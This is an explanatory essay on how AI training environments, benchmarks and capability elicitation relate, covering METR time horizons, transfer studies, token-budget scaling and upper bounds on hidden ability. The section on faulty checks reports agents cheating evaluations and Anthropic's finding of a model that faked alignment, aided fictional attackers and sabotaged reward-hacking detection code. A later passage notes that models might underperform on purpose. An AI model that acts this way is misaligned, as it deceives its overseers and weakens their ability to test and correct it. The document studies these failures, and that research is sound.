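An evaluation of programming ability has the same parts as a training environment. An evaluator averages the scores and publishes the result, while a trainer uses them to adjust the model's weights. Anyone who has the evaluation's files can therefore turn it into a training environment by connecting its scores to a training algorithm.

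Training a model on an evaluation's own tasks would make its score almost meaningless. But if the evaluation tests bug fixing, a developer can also collect thousands of similar bugs from other projects and package them with the same tools and the same kind of tests. This isn't cheating in the ordinary sense, since the model does learn to fix bugs. However, a high score after heavy practice on that kind of task may show only that the practice worked, whereas the same score without any such practice would suggest broad competence.

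### Why scores might run ahead of usefulness

In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said it was confusing that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic effect lagged far behind. One of his examples was a model that tries to fix a bug and introduces a second one, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He suggested an explanation that goes roughly as follows:

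1. Pre-training uses all the text available, so nobody has to decide what to train on.
2. Reinforcement learning forces a decision, because people have to build each environment.
3. Developers want good scores when they release a model, so they take ideas for environments from the evaluations.
4. Models carry over poorly from the tasks they practised to other tasks.

Together these would make scores rise faster than usefulness. If practice raised a model's score on one kind of task by 30 percentage points, and a fifth of the gain carried over to the work customers want done, customers would see an improvement of only six points. If models generalised well, practising for the tests would improve their other work too, and it would matter much less where the ideas for environments came from.

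Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers gather every competition problem and then generate variations on them.

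The comparison is persuasive about scores but less so about training. Someone who does well after 100 hours of practice was probably more talented to begin with, so the same result is better evidence of talent when it took less practice. This doesn't mean that the first student's extra 9,900 hours of practice made them a worse programmer.

Patel saw two possible remedies. Developers could build more varied environments, so that a model practises making good applications as well as winning programming contests. Or they could find a training method that lets a model learn more from each environment, so that skill in contests turns into good judgement about code. Sutskever was mainly interested in the second. He pointed out that people learn mathematics and programming quickly, although neither existed for most of human evolution, and took this as a sign that people have a better method of learning.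 He said he had opinions about what that method might be but could not discuss them freely.

His account of how companies choose environments rests partly on what he had heard, and he thought they copied evaluations inadvertently. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, Taylor, who led the development of Meta's Galactica model, complained instead that people generally build the wrong kind of environments, such as puzzles and games, without first asking which new abilities they want to encourage. Taylor also said there were too few good evaluations of real-life work. A developer who takes ideas from evaluations will then neglect that work, even without intending to inflate a score.

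The slow economic effect is weak evidence for Sutskever's claim about carry-over, because companies may be slow to adopt tools that work. Experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on another are more informative.

### From mathematics to other subjects

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models, all of them good at mathematics, on other kinds of task. Some of these also required reasoning, such as science questions, programming and planning. Others, such as conversation and following instructions, required much less. The paper uses a "Transferability Index" to compare the models. A simple index of this kind divides one relative gain by another:

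transfer = relative gain on other tasks / relative gain in mathematics

If a model improves from 40% to 60% in mathematics, its relative gain is 50%. If it also improves from 50% to 55% on science questions, its relative gain there is 10%, and the index is 10% divided by 50%, or 0.2. A negative value means that the model got worse at the other tasks. The index is unreliable for models that barely improved in mathematics, because dividing by a number close to zero exaggerates small changes elsewhere.

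Some of the models also improved in other subjects and some did not. The models differed in their starting points, training data and methods, so this comparison alone can't explain why. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning generally improved the model in other subjects too, whereas supervised fine-tuning often damaged its general abilities, much as Bansal and colleagues found with their smaller model. How well gains carry over to other subjects therefore depends on how a model is trained.

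How well training generalises also depends on the subject. The cross-domain study that found an expansion on Zebra Puzzles assembled 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation (such as predicting a program's output) and reading tables. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on one of the other subjects, but they improved much at logic, simulation and reading tables only when they trained on the subject itself. Training on all six subjects produced models with 7 and 32 billion weights that beat the best comparable open models by 7.9 and 6.7 percentage points across 17 tests, although the range of subjects was not the only difference between the models.

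The subjects that improved easily are the ones most common in pre-training text. This suggests that much of what looks like transfer is elicitation. A model trained on a lot of mathematics may need only the habit of working step by step and checking the result, which it can pick up from programming problems. If the model was trained on few puzzles of a certain kind, a general habit helps less and it has to learn how to solve them.

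Training on a game gives a more extreme example. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by having it play Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, against copies of itself. Its results improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. The game involves some estimation of odds but can't teach anyone to solve competition geometry, so the training must have brought out or strengthened something the model already had. This also counts against a simple reading of Taylor's complaint, since even a game can have wide effects. However, random rewards also improved a Qwen model's mathematics. Repeating the poker experiment with a coin toss deciding the winner would show how much of the gain came from learning to play well.

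### More environments and more varied ones

Skills can fail to carry over within a single game if a model practises on too few levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) used 16 simple video games in which software can generate any number of levels. The researchers trained small neural networks, with no pre-training on text, on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Networks trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

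In several of the games, once there were enough practice levels, adding more also raised the score on the practice levels themselves. Variety apparently made it easier to learn the game than to memorise the solutions. A pre-trained language model brings much more knowledge to a new task and should need fewer examples. But the experiment shows that the number of tasks in an environment can be misleading if it includes repeated attempts, since 100,000 attempts at 100 levels provide no more variety than the 100 levels contain.

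DeepSeek compared different kinds of training environment for language models in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The company used software to generate about 1,800 artificial environments with their own tools and automatic checks. One task was to plan a trip that met a long list of conditions. A model trained by reinforcement learning only on such tasks improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning only on programming and web search, did no better on those tests than a model with neither kind of training.

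This supports Patel's first remedy, but the comparison changed several things at once. The artificial environments contained far fewer tasks than the programming and search ones but were more varied. They also resembled the outside tests more closely, since both involved carrying out a request with unfamiliar tools, so the improvement may have come more from similarity than from variety. Researchers could separate the two effects by training models with the same total number of attempts spread over 10, 100 or 1,000 environments, then testing each model on tasks unlike any of those environments.

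The failures on long chains of algebra problems in *Select and Improve* suggest that each training environment, even in a varied set, needs some versions that the model can already solve occasionally.

Patel's other remedy, better learning from each environment, has less evidence behind it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improves performance in other subjects somewhat, but mainly in those the model already knew well. No method tested in these experiments made a model good at something unfamiliar by training it on something else.

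### Where agents are strong and where they are weak

METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. It gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

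Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of ten hours and b at 0.86, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks. These are the times people take, and the model may be much faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's results with a new set of tasks, which includes much longer tasks and more that are open-ended. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the time horizon on METR's original plot had been doubling every four months. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at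 programming.

Models do best when feedback is clear and fast. One of METR's tests is a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. An agent can change the training code, run it and see at once whether the time has fallen. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on its strong performance on this test and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

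Designing an evaluation requires more judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers scored the results. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The same article says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

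Agents can still do poorly when feedback is clear but slow. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a new way of training AI models. They compared the results with a method from a recent paper that the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could measure whether an idea worked, and they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' method. Each experiment takes time and money, so an agent has to choose well among many ideas before it gets any feedback, whereas in a speedrun it can try one small change after another.

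Results from ordinary work support this. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to calculate the length of task their models could complete 80% of the time inside those companies. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If success falls with task length as in the ten-hour example, a model would complete only about 16% of tasks at OpenAI at the length where benchmark scores imply 80% success.

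Sutskever's argument predicts a gap that large, but the gap could have other causes. Naam compared the companies' figures with time horizons converted from an index of many test scores, not with METR's direct measurements, and an error in the conversion would widen or narrow the gap. Employees may also give a model the tasks they find hardest, or leave out background that a colleague would already know. A new employee would probably score lower under those conditions too.

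### Missing ability or missing elicitation?

A model that fails to design a useful evaluation may lack the necessary judgement, or may have it and not use it. Reinforcement learning has mostly rewarded tasks with checkable answers, so an ability in other areas could have stayed latent because no training environment brought it out.

Repeated attempts are the usual way to look for such an ability, but here they are expensive because an expert has to read every design. If METR's staff read 20 designs from a model and found none useful, the model's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. At that rate, most batches of 20 would contain a useful design, and a user with a good way of choosing would find it. The model can't choose well itself if its judgement is poor. Scoring arguments tests that judgement, since the model only has to recognise quality. A model that scores arguments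 poorly probably can't pick out its best design either, although judging an argument and judging an evaluation are different skills.

METR's access also limits what it can conclude. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, which lets a tester send prompts to a model without seeing its weights. Hofstätter and colleagues found that fine-tuning sometimes recovered abilities that no prompt could. Anthropic or another developer could fine-tune a model on a few dozen rated arguments and test it on new arguments about different subjects. A sharp improvement would suggest that the model could already tell good arguments from bad and had only misunderstood what the raters wanted. If improvement took thousands of examples, the training would seem more likely to have taught the model this ability.

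Models have become better at designing evaluations over the past year, but the improvement alone doesn't show why. Newer models may have learned more in pre-training, or their developers may have trained them on tasks that require more judgement. In either case, current models can't reliably do this work for a user who has no expert to check the results. The explanation does matter for predicting what the next round of training could bring out.

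### When a model learns from a faulty check

A scoring rule can also reward the wrong thing. Reward hacking is possible with automatic checks as well as with trained scoring models, and the harder the task, the more a small fault in the check matters. Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts:

| Honest success rate | Share of passes that are undeserved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 8% |
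| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

If about 1% of attempts earn reward without really solving the task, the effect on training depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. When it can already do the task half the time, nearly all the reward goes to real successes. When it succeeds honestly only once in 1,000 attempts, about ten out of every 11 rewards go to bad attempts, and training makes whatever produced them more common. The trainer can't distinguish these attempts from real successes using a single score for the whole rollout.

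Testers can also mistake cheating for ability if they don't read the recorded attempts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes agents that appeared to succeed at long tasks but had cheated the evaluation. When tasks were hard, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to seem to have done so. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

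Anthropic found that the effects of learning to reward hack can spread beyond the tasks where a model learns it. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), its researchers added documents about reward hacking to the training text of a pre-trained model. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real programming environments from Anthropic's own training runs, choosing ones with checks they knew a model could exploit. The model learned to exploit them, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly on tests unrelated to passing programming checks.

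The model reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims in about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals. It cooperated with fictional attackers. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Nobody had rewarded the model for any of this. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Its good behaviour failed to carry over to unfamiliar tasks, much like the skills Sutskever was worried about.

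In a technique Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the check was acceptable in this setting. The model still exploited it almost every time it could, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is probably because cheating is associated with other kinds of dishonesty in text written by people. If a model learns to cheat against its instructions, training strengthens the whole pattern, whereas exploiting a check with permission is closer to playing a game by its rules.

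This resembles what Wang and colleagues found when they replaced "okay" with "chicken". In both cases, the text's effect depended on what the model had learned to associate with it. Anthropic's experiment shows that the way a task is described can change what a model learns from the same rewards. It can't show how often such misbehaviour arises in normal training, because it involved deliberately exploitable environments and added documents.

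### Building better environments and tests

To find out whether training generalises, developers need to test the model on whole families of tasks that they left out of training. If a model is trained to fix bugs, testing it on a random tenth of the bugs from the same projects only shows whether it can fix similar ones. With 12 families of tasks, for example, developers could train on nine and test on the other three, then repeat the experiment with a different three held out. The number of families matters more than the number of tasks, because three families with 1,000 tasks each still provide only three examples of generalising to a new family.

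Checks should be as hard as possible to exploit. Running them outside the part of the system that the model can change helps, as does hiding some of the tests from the model. Somebody should also read a sample of the attempts that passed. If 1% of passes are undeserved, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reading is most valuable on tasks the model almost never solves, because undeserved passes can outnumber real ones there. Anthropic's researchers also found that preventing the model from exploiting the checks, or making its later safety training more varied, reduced the wider misbehaviour.

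Developers can train for an evaluation even when its questions are secret. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about METR's original tasks, argues that a developer could raise its model's score by training on the subjects METR was known to use, such as machine learning and cybersecurity. The post counted only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths. If those 14 alone determined a model's time horizon, going from seven successes to nine would appear to roughly double it. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, so the real effect would be smaller, but a few lucky results could still look like months of progress.

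New questions offer some protection. In the Interconnects interview, Taylor gave little weight to the benchmark scores a company publishes on release day. Taylor put more trust in the odd tests users try a day later, which the developer probably didn't prepare for, and thought real confidence takes a week or two of use. Owen and Bye got a similar benefit by choosing a discovery too recent for the models to have read about. That benefit ends once a newer model's training text includes the paper, and the evaluators then have to find another discovery.

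## How much ability stays hidden, and whether testing can bound it

Evaluators learn more from a well-built test when a model passes it than when it fails. A model that breaks into a test computer system without cheating has shown that it can, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluators chose the wrong prompt, the wrong scaffold or too small a budget. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) quotes Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who wrote that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but cannot establish upper bounds.

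Repeating a test removes only part of the doubt. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, its success rate with that set-up is very probably below 1%, but this puts no limit on its success rate with another set-up. More attempts with the plain prompt would have measured Olmo-3-7B's low maths score more precisely without revealing how much "Okay" could raise it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a test configuration unless it also describes how the researchers elicited the ability.

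### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

Safety rules often depend on a model failing a test. A developer may promise stronger safeguards for any model that can substantially help someone build a biological weapon. To release a model without those safeguards, the developer has to show that it is below this threshold, but a low score shows only that it was below the threshold in that test.

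Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that can solve more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with two million tokens per attempt but might solve 30% with 50 million. That model would be under the limit with the smaller budget and could exceed it with the larger one, without any change to its weights.

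A developer can allow for this by leaving a safety margin, such as acting at 10% when the real limit is 20%. In AISI's example, that margin would still be too small. To choose a good margin, the developer needs a rough idea of how much ability the tests missed, and people disagree about how much tests usually miss.

### The overhang dispute

Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open-weight models at the company Conjecture, argued in a forum post that developers leave much of each model's ability unexplored. The post, *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*, makes roughly this argument:

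1. People go on finding new abilities in a model as they improve their prompts and scaffolds and learn more about how it works.
2. Developers have to choose between exploring the current model and building the next one, and competition pushes them to build.
3. Each leading model therefore has abilities that nobody has found yet.
4. Safety rules take effect when a test shows that a model has reached a limit. By then, its real ability may be far past the limit.

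On this view, a pause in training new models would not stop progress, because people would keep finding better ways to use existing ones. Alfour also saw a difficulty in studying the problem, because anyone who finds hidden abilities also makes the models more capable.

One critic asked for an example of something useful that current models could do but nobody was getting them to do, leaving aside huge spending on computation. Alfour listed methods that might bring out more ability, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds, but did not name a specific ability. Alfour also replied that people would know much more about using these models in three years, just as they had learned a lot in the previous three. The history of step-by-step prompting supports this, but Alfour's argument includes no estimate of how much remains to be found.

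Another critic proposed a better test, checking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match the newest ones when elicited as well as possible. If they couldn't, most of the recent progress must have come from new training, and the older models' hidden ability must have been smaller than that progress.

The leading reply came from a commenter who guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. The commenter gave three reasons:

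- Reinforcement learning has already brought out much of the ability that is easy to reach, at least on the kinds of task that developers train on.
- Models may be able to do much better on messy tasks with no clear check. But testers can roughly limit how much better by assuming that a model could do as well on those tasks as it does on the ones it was trained for.
- Spending far more on computation, up to the cost of human wages or beyond, might give results that would otherwise arrive 6 to 12 months later. That would be too expensive to be practical.

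Older work gives the first reason some support. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed methods such as tools, prompts and scaffolds that improve a model after its main training. To compare these methods, they converted each gain into the extra training computation that would have raised the score equally, so a scaffold that helps as much as ten times the training computation has a tenfold gain. However, the models they covered came before developers began training models at length to reason. METR (2024) then tested the raw pre-trained version of GPT-4 and two released versions as agents. Another commenter in the dispute recalled that METR's own efforts to improve the agents had achieved much less than OpenAI's further training. The commenter also noted that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench, a programming test, with little more than a command line, compared with 74% in a better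 scaffold.

All of this concerns programming and similar tasks, which developers train on heavily. Alfour accepted that people had already found the easiest improvements but thought the overhang had grown in other ways, because companies put far more effort into larger models. Alfour also argued that a safety test is reliable only if the evaluators are better at elicitation than researchers will be over the next two, five or ten years. This standard is too strict for a model its developer can withdraw, but about right for one whose weights anyone can download.

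### Whether trained tasks give a ceiling

The commenter's second reason amounts to a rule for estimating an upper bound:

best possible score on a messy task ≤ score on trained tasks of similar difficulty

Suppose a model completes 80% of programming tasks that take a person four hours, but only 20% of four-hour negotiations. The rule implies that better elicitation could add at most 60 percentage points to its negotiation score. This is only an upper bound, because the model may lack some of the ability needed to gain those 60 points.

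The rule requires a measure of difficulty that works across subjects. The obvious choice is how long a task takes a person, but a four-hour negotiation may be easier or harder for a model than a four-hour programming task. The rule also assumes that reinforcement learning has brought out nearly all of a model's ability on the trained tasks, at the budget the testers use. As the commenter acknowledged, it isn't simple to work out how results transfer from one kind of task to another.

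A model can also be better at something nobody trained it to do than at the tasks it was trained for. Language models are trained on far more text than any person could read, so one might recognise the author of an anonymous account from their writing style. Testers could not use its programming score to bound that ability. The commenter thought narrow superhuman skills like this were possible but had not seen them matter much so far.

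The ceiling also becomes less useful as models improve. When GPT-5 was new, testers could assume that a model was as good at every dangerous task as it was at programming and often still conclude that the risk was low. Models have since become much better at programming. METR found that they are still weaker at tasks that require judgement, but the assumption ignores that weakness by design, so a developer who applied it to a leading model today might rule out very few dangerous abilities.

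A further objection is that today's elicitation methods will probably stop working well once models can do things that people can't demonstrate or grade. This could happen gradually, with no obvious sign. The commenter who raised this called the argument tentative, and no measurements support it. Still, the rule relies on elicitation continuing to work as well on trained tasks as it has so far.

### What an upper bound would require

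*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the assumptions in more detail. It describes a capability evaluation as four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into the company's code each month, and builds a test task that resembles the risky one. The developer then elicits the best performance it can on that task and uses the result to estimate the most harm the model could do in real use.

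This works only if the testers are at least as good at eliciting the ability as the people they are worried about. Redwood Research gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. The team could not outdo everyone who experiments with open models, but it could read the same published methods as the terrorists.

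Testers' time matters as well as their skill. A hundred contractors working ten eight-hour days put in 8,000 hours, which ten thousand users would match in less than an hour each. Any user who found a better method could also publish it. A team skilled enough to stand in for lone terrorists might still be far less capable than a government's hackers. A developer therefore has to say whose abilities its testers are meant to match.

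The second requirement is that nothing important changes after the test. Better scaffolds and training methods can make the same model more dangerous, so Redwood Research proposes treating each result as valid for a limited period and repeating the test as methods improve. A developer can respond to a worse result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model if it stays on the developer's servers, but it can't take back public weights, and it probably can't assemble a team that could match the whole field of machine learning. Even the commenter who doubted that the overhang had grown thought a moderate effort might make models much more helpful for biological weapons, and that open-weight models could therefore be more dangerous than they seem.

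Results also have to carry over from the test to real use. Suppose a developer tries to bring out an ability by fine-tuning the model on five dangerous tasks, then tests it on five others. If the model does badly on a test task for a reason that affects none of the training tasks, the training may not fix the problem. Ten tasks are too few to rule this out.

Fine-tuning can also fail because the examples are worse than what the model could produce itself. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might learn a strategy that suits it less well than its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem only if the agent sometimes tries the better strategy.

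Developers can check their elicitation methods on models in which researchers have deliberately hidden an ability, such as the password-locked models. But researchers can hide only abilities they already know about, so success on these models doesn't show that the methods would reveal an ability nobody has seen. A model might also underperform on purpose, which would weaken any bound that testing puts on its hidden abilities.

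Redwood Research concludes that how well elicitation works is an empirical question, and accepts simplifying assumptions for now if companies state them clearly. A developer that meets these conditions could reasonably claim that a specific group of people, using current methods, could not get a model on the developer's servers to do a specific task, which is much narrower than claiming that the model can't do it.

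### Scores that rise with the token budget

The dispute also depended on how much more a model can do with more computation, which researchers have since measured. Much of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where *Import AI 438* (Clark, 2025) had already described a capability overhang. AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on private "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used software that condensed the model's earlier work so the model could keep going. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

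In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared time horizons at two budgets. These horizons are for an 80% success rate, whereas METR's are for 50%.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier at the time of the study | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that the frontier time horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A rise from 2 to 14 hours is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at that rate. The commenter's guess of 6 to 12 months was therefore fairly close for these tasks, but the claim that such results would be too expensive to matter was inaccurate. In the March tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost AISI around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, far less than a security expert would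 charge for 14 hours of work.

Models also seemed to be improving faster when tested with a larger token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss more of their ability with each generation.

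AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises with the time a person takes to do it, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a small budget rules out the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. But tokens can't have been the only limit. If they had been, this relationship implies that a budget 20 times as large would have made the time horizon at least 20 times as long, but the frontier horizon became only seven times as long.

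The gains were much less consistent outside cybersecurity. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five other tests. The table shows how much the models' scores rose on average when the budget exceeded the largest that evaluators typically use.

| Test | Usual limit | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
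|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in programming are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. On HealthBench the usual budget is tiny, yet every model had stopped improving within it. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, each worth more than eight percentage points.

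Measured ability also depends on the scoring method. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and gave it credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it didn't. As with pass@k, these scores overstate what a user with no way to check the answers would get.

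These experiments covered three generations of Claude and GPT models released between May 2025 and March 2026, all in the same scaffold. When every model had a large token budget, the newer ones usually still scored higher. Better prompts, fine-tuning or a different scaffold might have narrowed the gap further.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* likewise finds diminishing returns from extra tokens across several tests. AISI's cybersecurity results fit this pattern, since each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.3 doublings, and another gain of the same size would take a billion tokens per attempt. Still, the first few doublings require few extra tokens, and a test that omits them can miss a lot of ability.

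If a model's score is still rising when the token budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound on its ability. If the score has levelled off, more tokens probably won't help much in that set-up. A different scaffold might still raise the score, as OpenHands and PI did for different models on Terminal-Bench, so a flat curve doesn't establish an upper bound.

### Elicitation before release

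According to Redwood Research, developers commonly bring out dangerous abilities for testing in two ways. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained to carry out every request, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. This version may still avoid dangerous tasks if its training included none. The other is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, which takes more work because each ability needs its own training examples.

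Outside testers increasingly examine models before the public can use them. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A result for one version of a model therefore may not hold for the next, even if both have the same name. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information about how the companies used them.

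AISI's *Science of Evaluations* lists a protocol for elicitation experiments that AISI published in July 2025. AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and reports how the results change. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens no longer widen the range of tasks a model can solve, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Such predictions could fail if a model suddenly became able to finish a long task just beyond the tested range.

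Testing costs rise quickly when testers vary the prompt and scaffold as well as the budget. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,600. Repeating this with ten prompts in each of four scaffolds would cost about $140,000 for one model.

Irregular recommends measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already failed. The lowest point is a good estimate of what an attack would cost, but testers looking for the most a model can do should use a larger budget, because an attacker who needs only one success might be willing to pay more.

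Another approach is to study a few long, realistic tasks closely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends letting people step in when an agent gets stuck on something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a broken server or a check that the user is human. This is practical for five tasks but not for 500. The paper describes the aim as finding the upper bound of what agents can achieve, meaning their best performance instead of their average. For a safety threshold, a success found this way is still a lower bound, because the agent might achieve more with a better set-up.

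*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that developers should publish their test results as lower bounds, together with the prompts, tools and other conditions they used, so that others know what the tests left out. It also recommends that developers who keep a model on their own servers continue monitoring it, because they can see how users bring out its abilities. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to do its elicitation testing beforehand, since it will have no control over the model afterwards.
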